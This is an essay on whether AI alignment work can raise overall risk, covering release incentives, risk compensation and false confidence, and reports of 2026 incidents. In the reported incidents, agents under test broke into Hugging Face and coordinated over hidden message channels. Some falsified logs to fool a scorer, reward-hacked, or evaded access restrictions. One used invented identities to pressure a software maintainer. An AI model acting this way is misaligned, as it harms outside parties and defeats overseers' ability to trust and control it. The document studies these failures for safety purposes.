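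Opponents reply that the same weaknesses hold back ordinary AI research. A model that gets better at messy questions about alignment will probably get better at messy questions about how to build a stronger model. They cite the discovery that language models reason better when asked to think step by step. This discovery helped inspire later reasoning models, although it had seemed like a harmless way to get more out of existing ones.

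Faster progress would also leave less time to campaign for a pause or work out how to verify an agreement. And developers may be unable to trust an AI system with alignment research, a problem that making the system more skilled won't solve.

The proposal's defenders sometimes say that outsiders are unlikely to speed up a field in which companies invest billions. This is hard to reconcile with their belief that the abilities they want are neglected and easy to improve. The two claims would be consistent if those abilities had few other uses, and philosophy may be the best candidate for such an ability. Even the proposal's opponents aren't certain that the work would do more harm than good. A technique that improved one narrow ability and couldn't be adapted to improve others would be evidence for the proposal.

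### Choosing work by its ratio of safety to usefulness

Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and charities favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it makes AI more useful. They think more useful AI is often good for society, but that companies will pay for it anyway. Companies have weaker reasons to reduce large-scale risks, because competitors may overtake them while they do so and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

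They give several examples of work that might have a high ratio:

- training systems not to seek more power than a task requires
- detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way
- making systems honest, though this also makes them better at answering everyday questions
- deliberately creating small, contained examples of misaligned models so that researchers can study them

Some expert reviewers of their paper disagreed with these examples. The ratio is hard to measure partly because the same technique often affects both sides of it, as RLHF does. Usefulness shows up quickly in sales and test scores, but a project that lowers the chance of a rare catastrophe may leave no visible sign that it worked. Researchers who need funding also have a reason to exaggerate the safety benefits.

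A ratio also doesn't measure scale. Suppose project A removes two units of risk and adds one unit of usefulness, while project B removes six and adds four. A has the better ratio, 2 against 1.5. If each unit of usefulness creates half a unit of new risk by speeding up AI, A removes 1.5 units overall and B removes four, so B is better. If each unit of usefulness creates 1.4 units of risk, A removes 0.6 and B removes 0.4, so A is better. To choose between them, a funder has to estimate how much risk extra usefulness creates, which Christiano and his critic couldn't agree on. Guest and colleagues do allow for lower ratios as a funder spends more, since the projects with the highest ratios may already have enough money.

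They suggest asking outside experts to assess each project and requiring researchers to explain in detail why their work reduces risk, so that others can look for flaws in the argument. They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, though this would make it harder for other scientists to check those findings or build on them.

Ren and colleagues want every new safety test to report how closely its scores track capability. A direct way to judge a technique is to train two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without, and compare their safety and capability. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a test becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easier way to raise the score. Laboratory comparisons also can't show what a developer will do with a safer model, such as release it sooner.

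## Can making a system safer increase total risk?

A technique that makes an AI system less likely to cause an accident on any given task can still lead to more accidents in total. The developer may release the system sooner, and customers may use it more often and watch it less closely. Whether the technique does more good than harm depends on how strong these reactions are.

### When does a developer release a system?

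Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly in situations that differ from its training. Critch gave research on it one point out of ten, partly because he expected companies to use the results mainly to release more AI technology sooner. Christiano replied that Critch seemed to assume that developers release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Critch agreed that this was more or less his assumption.

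Suppose a company will release a travel-booking agent once it completes 96 per cent of jobs without a serious mistake. The agent manages 90 per cent today and improves by one point a month, so the company will release it in six months. If researchers find a technique that immediately adds three points, the company will release the agent in three months instead. Customers get the agent sooner, but it makes as many mistakes on release day as it would have without the technique.

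Christiano thought it more plausible that developers consider several qualities together. They might release a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to a certain total. Suppose both scores are 60 today and rise by three points a month, and the developer is waiting for a total of 150. It will release the system after five months, when each score is 75. If a new technique adds 12 points to reliability today, the developer will release the system after three months, with reliability at 81 and speed at 69. The system comes out two months earlier, six points more reliable and six points slower.

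So half of the improvement remains on release day in this example. In general, if reliability has a weight of *w* in the decision, speed has a weight of 1 − *w*, and both improve at the same rate, then a fraction 1 − *w* of the improvement remains. Critch replied to Christiano that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it can roughly be treated as the only factor. If reliability had a weight of 90 per cent, only 1.2 of the 12 points would remain, and the release would come 3.6 months earlier.

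The two models therefore differ in how much weight they give reliability, and Critch's is the extreme case in which only reliability counts. The right weight probably varies between products. Companies released early chatbots that often invented facts, because people found them useful anyway. An airline would want far more reliability from software that lands a plane. Critch's assumption may become more accurate as companies give AI agents work in which one mistake can be expensive.

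Critch thought that contributing to robustness research did little directly for humanity's long-term survival, but he still recommended learning about it.

### The dangerous valley

An earlier release does the most damage when the developer gains from it and everyone else loses. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", a range of safety levels at which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

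They give no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the valley. Suppose a developer gains 10 by releasing a system and loses 100 if it causes a major accident, while society as a whole gains 20 from the release and loses 10,000 from the accident. The developer profits on average if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent (10/100), but society benefits on average only if the chance is below 0.2 per cent (20/10,000).

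| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected result if it releases | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | Yes | −480 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | Yes | 10 |

Cutting the chance of an accident from 20 to 5 per cent makes the system itself three-quarters less dangerous. But the developer then decides to release it, so society's expected loss rises from zero to 480. Only a much larger improvement, to 0.1 per cent, leaves society better off than it would be without the release.

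Making the system safer is harmful here only because it changes the developer's decision. If the chance of an accident had been 9 per cent to begin with, the developer would have released the system anyway, and cutting the chance to 5 per cent would have reduced society's expected loss from 880 to 480. Judging a safety technique therefore requires knowing what the developer would have done without it.

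Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can also push society into the valley, since they influence whether a developer releases a system. A similar valley may exist for decisions to start or continue training, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous before release.

The problem arises because a company bears only part of the losses its system causes. Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

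Reputation narrows the gap somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, which might give it stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. In a later theoretical study, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost of its errors, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition between these firms generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. But the analysis covers lower-impact errors that harm the paying customer, so it gives little reason to expect the same incentive to work for a catastrophe that mostly harms other people.

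### More use can mean more accidents

Even if a safety technique doesn't affect the release date, it may affect how much people use the system. The expected number of incidents is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day and fails at one in 1,000 causes ten incidents a day. If a new version is ten times safer and people use it a hundred times as much, it handles a million tasks, fails at one in 10,000, and causes 100 incidents a day.

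Whether this is worse depends on whether people were already doing the additional tasks. If they were, and failed at one in 1,000, there were about 1,000 incidents a day in total, and the new system has prevented nine-tenths of them. If nobody was, the 90 extra incidents are a real increase, to be weighed against the benefit of 990,000 more tasks.

People may also supervise a safer system less. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in one task out of 100 and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of them, so one task in 1,000 does harm. If the developer then makes these errors five times rarer and the company stops paying for reviewers, one task in 500 does harm, twice the earlier rate.

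Large numbers of tasks also make it much harder to avoid every serious failure. Critch considered operations that people and AI systems might perform at least a million times, such as a person handing control of a task to an AI system or one AI system upgrading another. If any failure would be a catastrophe, each operation has to be 99.99994 per cent safe to give even a 55 per cent chance that all million go well, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. With 100 million operations, the acceptable failure rate for each would be a hundred times lower.

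Air travel shows that safety can improve faster than use grows, though aviation also has strict licensing and independent crash investigators. In the early 1970s, airlines carried fewer than half a billion passengers a year, and crashes often killed around 2,000 people a year. Airlines now carry more than four billion passengers a year, and crashes in most recent years have killed a few hundred people or fewer.

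Other evidence comes from research on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes some of the best-known studies. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman linked car safety rules, including compulsory seat belts, to more aggressive driving, and concluded that this cancelled out almost all of the protection. Later research mostly found a smaller effect, which would still leave people safer overall. Hagel and Meeuwisse (2004) linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

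Risk compensation does not always happen, either. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund that found it in some settings and not in others. It depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had over the situation. All four factors are high for an AI developer, which knows about its own safety measures, tests how well they work, can earn money by releasing a system sooner, and chooses the release date. This suggests that developers may compensate more than drivers do. However, almost all the research concerns people's own health and injuries, whereas most victims of an AI accident might have no connection to the developer.

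### Could it be better to fail early?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make the more radical argument that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and keeps becoming more powerful, safety measures that postpone its first failure will make that failure worse. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so a bystander who cares about her shouldn't give it to her.

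The argument that making a system safer can increase total risk doesn't apply to most safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't increase the harm it can do. For AI, the argument depends on three assumptions: that a serious failure is certain, that it will be worse if the system is more powerful, and that safety measures will leave the system more powerful when it first fails.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Others propose limiting the damage from a failure, as a net does for a falling climber. A third group points to what people could learn from the first failure, or to the good the system could do before it happens.

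Cappelen and colleagues raise three problems for the optimists' reply. Safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while a powerful system could do great damage by acting almost at random. And if AI systems get better at both protecting people and harming them, even a brief period when their ability to harm exceeds their ability to protect could be disastrous.

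Their argument is weaker if the danger is temporary. Suppose a failure could do 2 units of damage in a system's first year, 4 in its second, 8 in its third, 16 in its fourth and 32 in its fifth, after which researchers make the system completely safe. The table compares shutting the system down for good after a failure with carrying on as before, in which case it can fail again in later years.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage if people stop after the first failure | Expected damage if they carry on |
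|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 31.0 |
| 25% | 6.6 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 6.2 |

If people stop after the first failure, cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent makes things worse, because the system is more likely to become powerful before it fails. Cutting it to 10 per cent makes things better, because the system may well get through all five years without failing. This is another dangerous valley, and it appears even though decisions about releasing the system haven't changed. But if people learn nothing from failures, every improvement in safety helps. The argument against safety measures therefore depends on people responding well to early failures.

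Microsoft's Bing chatbot treated some users aggressively in 2023. Guest and colleagues think that Microsoft could have used existing techniques to make the chatbot less obviously misaligned, but that not doing so may have been good for the world. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem. If Microsoft had hidden the problem with techniques that might not work on more capable systems, people might have concluded that alignment was solved.

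### False confidence

The developer in the valley example knew the risk, but a safety technique can also make a system look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues cite a robot hand that was being trained to grasp objects. It learned to move between the camera and the object, which fooled the people rating it into thinking it was grasping the object.

In the valley example, suppose a technique changes how a system behaves in tests but not in the world. The developer thinks the chance of an accident has fallen from 20 to 5 per cent, when it is still 20. The developer releases the system, and society's expected loss is 1,980, about four times as much as if the improvement had been real. The developer loses too, so in this case better information would protect everyone even if the developer cared only about itself.

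Mistakes of this kind can happen without deception. A developer might train a model not to help people make dangerous viruses and overlook that it still gives advice on other pathogens. A regulator might see that today's models are fairly safe and wrongly assume that the same safety techniques will work on the next generation. Safetywashing may help a company improve its reputation or avoid regulation, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

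Successful tests can also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first 1,000 times under controlled conditions. Even if conditions never changed, a system with a failure rate of three in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million operations. Robustness research could help with this, which is one reason Critch considers it worth learning.

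A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor by most measures of alignment, but it also found "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". Later in 2026, after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that its assessment of newer models reflected "increased uncertainty".

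### What release decisions in 2026 show

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a case in which alignment and risk seem to have risen together. The company judged Claude Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, yet it rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than earlier ones, and people used it more autonomously. Its skill at software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at getting around restrictions.

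*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a passage in which Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice if clients follow the experienced guide up much harder mountains.

In June, Anthropic gave a similar rating to Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. These ratings don't show that better alignment caused the extra risk, because the models also became more capable. To separate the two causes, we would need to know how much freedom people would have given an equally capable but less reliable model. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it admitted finding errors in its training, monitoring,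 evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors made Mythos Preview a significant danger, but it said the same standard wouldn't be good enough for much more capable models.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview fits Christiano's model better than Critch's. Anthropic offered its best-aligned model only to certain customers, including partners who, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If reliability were all that mattered, the company should have been keen to sell the model to everyone. Presumably it also considered what attackers could do with the model.

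But safeguards can still lead to wider release, as Critch expected. By July, Anthropic was offering another highly capable model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic said the evidence suggested that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If Anthropic would have restricted Fable 5 without these safeguards, they made the model safer but also greatly increased the number of people who could use it.

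Restricting a model's release also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for research, coding and generating data, often with little human involvement. Some of the risks that most concern the company arise in this internal use, including that a model could secretly undermine safety research or tamper with the training of its successors.

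### Can liability and licensing close the valley?

The dangerous valley exists because the developer bears only a small part of the loss. If the law made the developer in the example pay for all 10,000 units of damage, the developer would release the system only if the chance of an accident was below 10/10,000, or 0.1 per cent. That is stricter than society's limit of 0.2 per cent, because the developer would bear the whole loss but receive only half the benefit.

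Liability works only if the company can pay and the victims can prove who harmed them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay what a court might order, though no company could compensate everyone for a large enough catastrophe. Proof may be the harder problem, because it is difficult to establish which of many interacting AI agents caused the damage. Courts are therefore unlikely to hold a developer responsible unless lawmakers change the rules. If victims could prove their case after only one accident in ten, the developer's expected payment would fall to 1,000. It would then release the system at any risk below 1 per cent, and the valley would still extend from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

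A licensing requirement could block the release before anyone is hurt. A commenter on Critch's post who had worked for a medical equipment company said that such companies must document every step of development and testing, and that the regulator can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. The commenter thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI systems without any new technology. Guest and colleagues also favour licensing, because a government's interests may be closer to society's than a company's.

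But there may also be a valley when a national government decides whether to allow a release. Suppose all 20 units of benefit go to the developer's country, which would suffer only a tenth of the damage. Its government would approve the release at any risk below 2 per cent, ten times the limit that would be best for the world. Governments could agree on a stricter limit, but they would face the obstacles to cooperation that aligned AI might help with.

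Other measures would change what the developer gains. Guest and colleagues suggest a "windfall clause", under which companies share any profits above a very high level. If this halved the developer's gain, its limit would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, which is still far too high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which developers divide their effort between performance and safety. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, making computing power more expensive leads developers to cut performance more than safety, so the systems they build are safer.

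Outside evaluators mainly reduce false confidence, because they have less reason than the developer to conclude that a system is ready. They don't change what the developer stands to gain from releasing it. Even if a perfectly accurate evaluator told the developer that the chance of an accident was 5 per cent, the developer would still release the system unless somebody could stop it. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long term.

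Developers can also make mistakes easier to reverse by keeping a model on their own servers, where they can restrict or withdraw it when a problem appears. They can't do this once people have downloaded the model. Restricting or withdrawing a model helps with problems that develop slowly, but not with an accident that is over before anyone notices.

Limiting how many developers can build the most dangerous systems would help too. Suppose ten developers can build them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is 65 per cent. Guest and colleagues suggest limiting access to very large computing clusters and protecting models from theft, though they warn that restrictions on computing could concentrate power.

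### Would less alignment work mean fewer releases?

The valley is an argument against alignment work only if developers would hold back badly aligned systems. A commenter called Nisan doubted that they would, in a comment under Critch's post. Companies have a reason to release systems with "slipshod" alignment, and a product that passes an internal review and doesn't immediately lead to a lawsuit could still be catastrophically misaligned.

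In the valley example, society's expected loss is 1,980 if somebody releases the system with a 20 per cent chance of an accident. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent guarantees a release, with an expected loss of 480. The safety work therefore lowers society's expected loss if the chance that somebody would otherwise have released the riskier system is above 480/1,980, or about 24 per cent. Competition makes a riskier release more likely, because a company that thinks its rivals are about to release a similar system has less to gain by waiting.

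Guest and colleagues list the dangerous valley third among four ways in which alignment work could backfire, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and think governments and charities can reduce these dangers enough to make their support for it highly beneficial. If those funders withdrew, companies would still pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful. Work that reduces rare, large-scale risks would be the most likely to disappear, and that work is needed to get a system out of the valley.

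## Do systems trained to be aligned still act unsafely on long tasks?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside people or companies while trying to complete a test. Some of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. The incidents are the most direct evidence so far on whether a competent system with alignment training is also safe.

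### What did the agents do?

The largest incident began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, from a target program. Under the instructions, it had to use one particular weakness and would fail if it used anything else. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the most its models could do.

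OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.

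According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran their own code in 41 server processes on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents started leaving one another messages during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, so OpenAI paused the tests, repaired the damage and restarted on 7 July. It noticed further suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after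 Hugging Face announced the break-in.

AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

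Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests in an outside company's environment. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of the environment.

### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another considered the same point and wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in.

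Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

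Unlike Christiano's assistant with the apples, who misunderstood what his employer wanted, these agents knew what OpenAI wanted and did something else, so they were misaligned even in the narrow sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The incident is therefore evidence that alignment training can fail when a task is long or impossible, but it is poor evidence that a truly aligned system can be dangerous.

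The Claude incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) preliminarily attributes them to two failures. One is recklessness, meaning that the models were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test. The other is motivated reasoning. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, and when they saw signs that it was real, they may have interpreted those signs in whatever way let them continue.

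An agent that sincerely believes it is in a simulation is unsafe because it doesn't know it could harm real people, but better information would fix the problem. Anthropic hasn't yet established what its models believed, and AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests it expected people to object, though it might have done the same if it thought the exercise was fictional.

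### What were they trying to achieve?

Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in late July, said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's August report also describes the agents as cheating by searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead found that, among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the main motive was understanding how the test was scored for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Many expressed both interests, with 97 interested in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions or records.

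Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

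At least a fifth of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain some falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small trials. The agents nearly always said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, and rarely wrote about deceiving humans. The incident therefore looks more like cheating on a test than rebellion, but it still involved a real break-in at Hugging Face.

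Agents whose own tasks were going badly volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This behaviour wasn't selfish, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have let another agent take the risk.

These findings about motive may be unreliable because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the transcript reading. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

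### Were the tests to blame?

Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to attack 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most agents that could solve their task had no reason to look for help.

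The other tests had faults too. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional company they were supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions that may be false.

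These corrections would probably have prevented many of the incidents, but faulty tests don't fully explain the behaviour. Some of AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Ordinary work is also full of impossible tasks and incomplete instructions. A customer may ask a travel agent for a seat on a flight that has sold out. A safe agent tells the customer there are no seats, and doesn't need a warning against breaking into the airline's booking system. A safe system has to act safely in situations that nobody anticipated, including badly designed tests.

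### Why are long tasks harder?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that some OpenAI staff had been using for research. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one test, it looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on the website.

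Earlier models had given up at that point. Being less persistent made them safer in this situation, but persistence is much of what makes an agent useful on a hard problem. The results the model should never have posted were also good enough that six successive record-setting entries in the contest cited them.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to do something harmful. Suppose each action has a one in 1,000 chance of being out of bounds. An agent that takes 100 actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one violation, while an agent that takes 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Similarly, the more reasoning OpenAI allowed an ExploitGym agent, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

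Communication between agents has a similar effect. If each agent had a one in 500 chance of discovering a way into Hugging Face, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would discover it is about 91 per cent. A message board lets that agent share the discovery with all the others, so they don't each have to make it themselves. Hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack within hours of one agent's breakthrough.

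OpenAI also found that models' recall of their instructions got worse as a task went on. Training them to recall instructions better kept them aligned for longer. In this case, making the models more capable also made them safer, because they could better recall the limits users had set.

Long tasks are also harder to supervise. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result no user would approve, so a system that checks actions one at a time may miss the problem. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, it found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious problems in the following weeks.

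OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The two cases involved different settings. The new safeguards protected staff using the long-running model, whereas OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had not focused on research tests like ExploitGym.

### Three explanations

There are three common ways to explain why agents with alignment training behaved like this, and they have different implications for the extension claim.

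| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment made the agents useful enough for people to give them such tasks | People give better-aligned agents more freedom, and incidents follow | AISI thought models with alignment training might not need explicit limits | Developers test dangerous abilities whether or not a model is aligned |
| Training that rewards results taught them to break rules, and growing capability let them succeed | Misbehaviour rises during such training, and is rarer in models that had fewer flawed training tasks | OpenAI's training records; Anthropic's experiment with flawed tasks | Neither company thinks this is the only cause |
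| Developers hadn't aligned them enough | Further alignment training reduces misbehaviour on the same tasks | Training on remembering instructions; Anthropic's results with alignment training | Good results in tests may not carry over to new situations |

The claim that alignment extends what unsafe systems can do holds only if the usefulness explanation is at least partly right. If flawed training fully explains the unsafe behavior, alignment techniques didn't cause it, because the developers were using a different kind of training to improve performance. If the agents needed more alignment, then alignment does make systems safer at their tasks, and developers haven't done enough of it.

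### What did training teach them?

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model and found many examples. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the site didn't allow, so it took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

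Each reward makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with a legitimate skill. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and they learned to look for other ways to do so when the tool wasn't available. This may also explain why so many agents helped strangers on the message board.

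A trend during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused the behaviour, because the model was also becoming more capable. An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to proof. The company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 tasks that its staff or monitoring software had identified as open to cheating. Researchers then put the model in simulated situations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other companies' simulated systems. It would also tamper with its reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied the grader.

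The same model before this training did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The first comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, because only the training changed. It doesn't show how much of the summer's trouble came from rewarding cheating, because the experiment concentrated flawed tasks that are normally scattered among many sound ones, and another language model simulated the results of every action.

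However, flawed tasks are common enough to matter. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use, including reward hacking and broken tasks. Staff were creating new tasks faster than the company could check them. In some cases the monitoring software correctly flagged a task, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning.

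Rewards meant to improve alignment can go wrong in the same way. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. More alignment training can therefore produce a model that only looks more honest.

Flawed training and insufficient alignment are compatible explanations, because rewarding a model for cheating may be what leaves it insufficiently aligned. They differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. Developers should remove flawed tasks if those are the main problem, but if they will never find them all, they also need to train models not to cheat when a task allows it. Anthropic found evidence that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking, and OpenAI plans to use both remedies.

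Outsiders still can't check most of this. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model from their report. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

### Did alignment put the agents in a position to do harm?

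The usefulness explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI gave its agents ExploitGym tasks to find out how dangerous the agents were, not because it trusted them. A developer would also want to test a badly aligned model this way, perhaps more urgently.

It fits the other cases better. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, and says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities grew. The better behaviour of earlier models seems to have made careful people less careful, much as a company might stop paying for reviewers once an agent makes fewer mistakes.

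OpenAI's long-running model is another example. Staff used it for real research because it was good at following a goal for a long time, and the same ability let it spend an hour getting round a restriction. But that ability may come more from training on long tasks than from alignment training, so this example supports both explanations.

OpenAI's response is clearer evidence that alignment affects how much people use a system. The company paused access when the model went beyond what it was allowed to do, and restored limited access only after improving the model's alignment and adding safeguards. The alignment work therefore helped return the model to use, though the new monitoring may have mattered just as much.

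To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time, for example by giving several versions of a model the same tasks and access but different alignment training. Anthropic's experiments are close to this. Researchers would also need to know how much more access people give to a model when its alignment improves, which none of the incident reports measures. The evidence that flawed training causes misbehaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that alignment leads people to take more risks, partly because developers have looked for the former.

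### Are some models more dangerous than others?

AISI's runs show a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference is less impressive than it looks because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from a single agent's campaign. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to use the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. If the first agent had stayed within its task, some of the others might have too.

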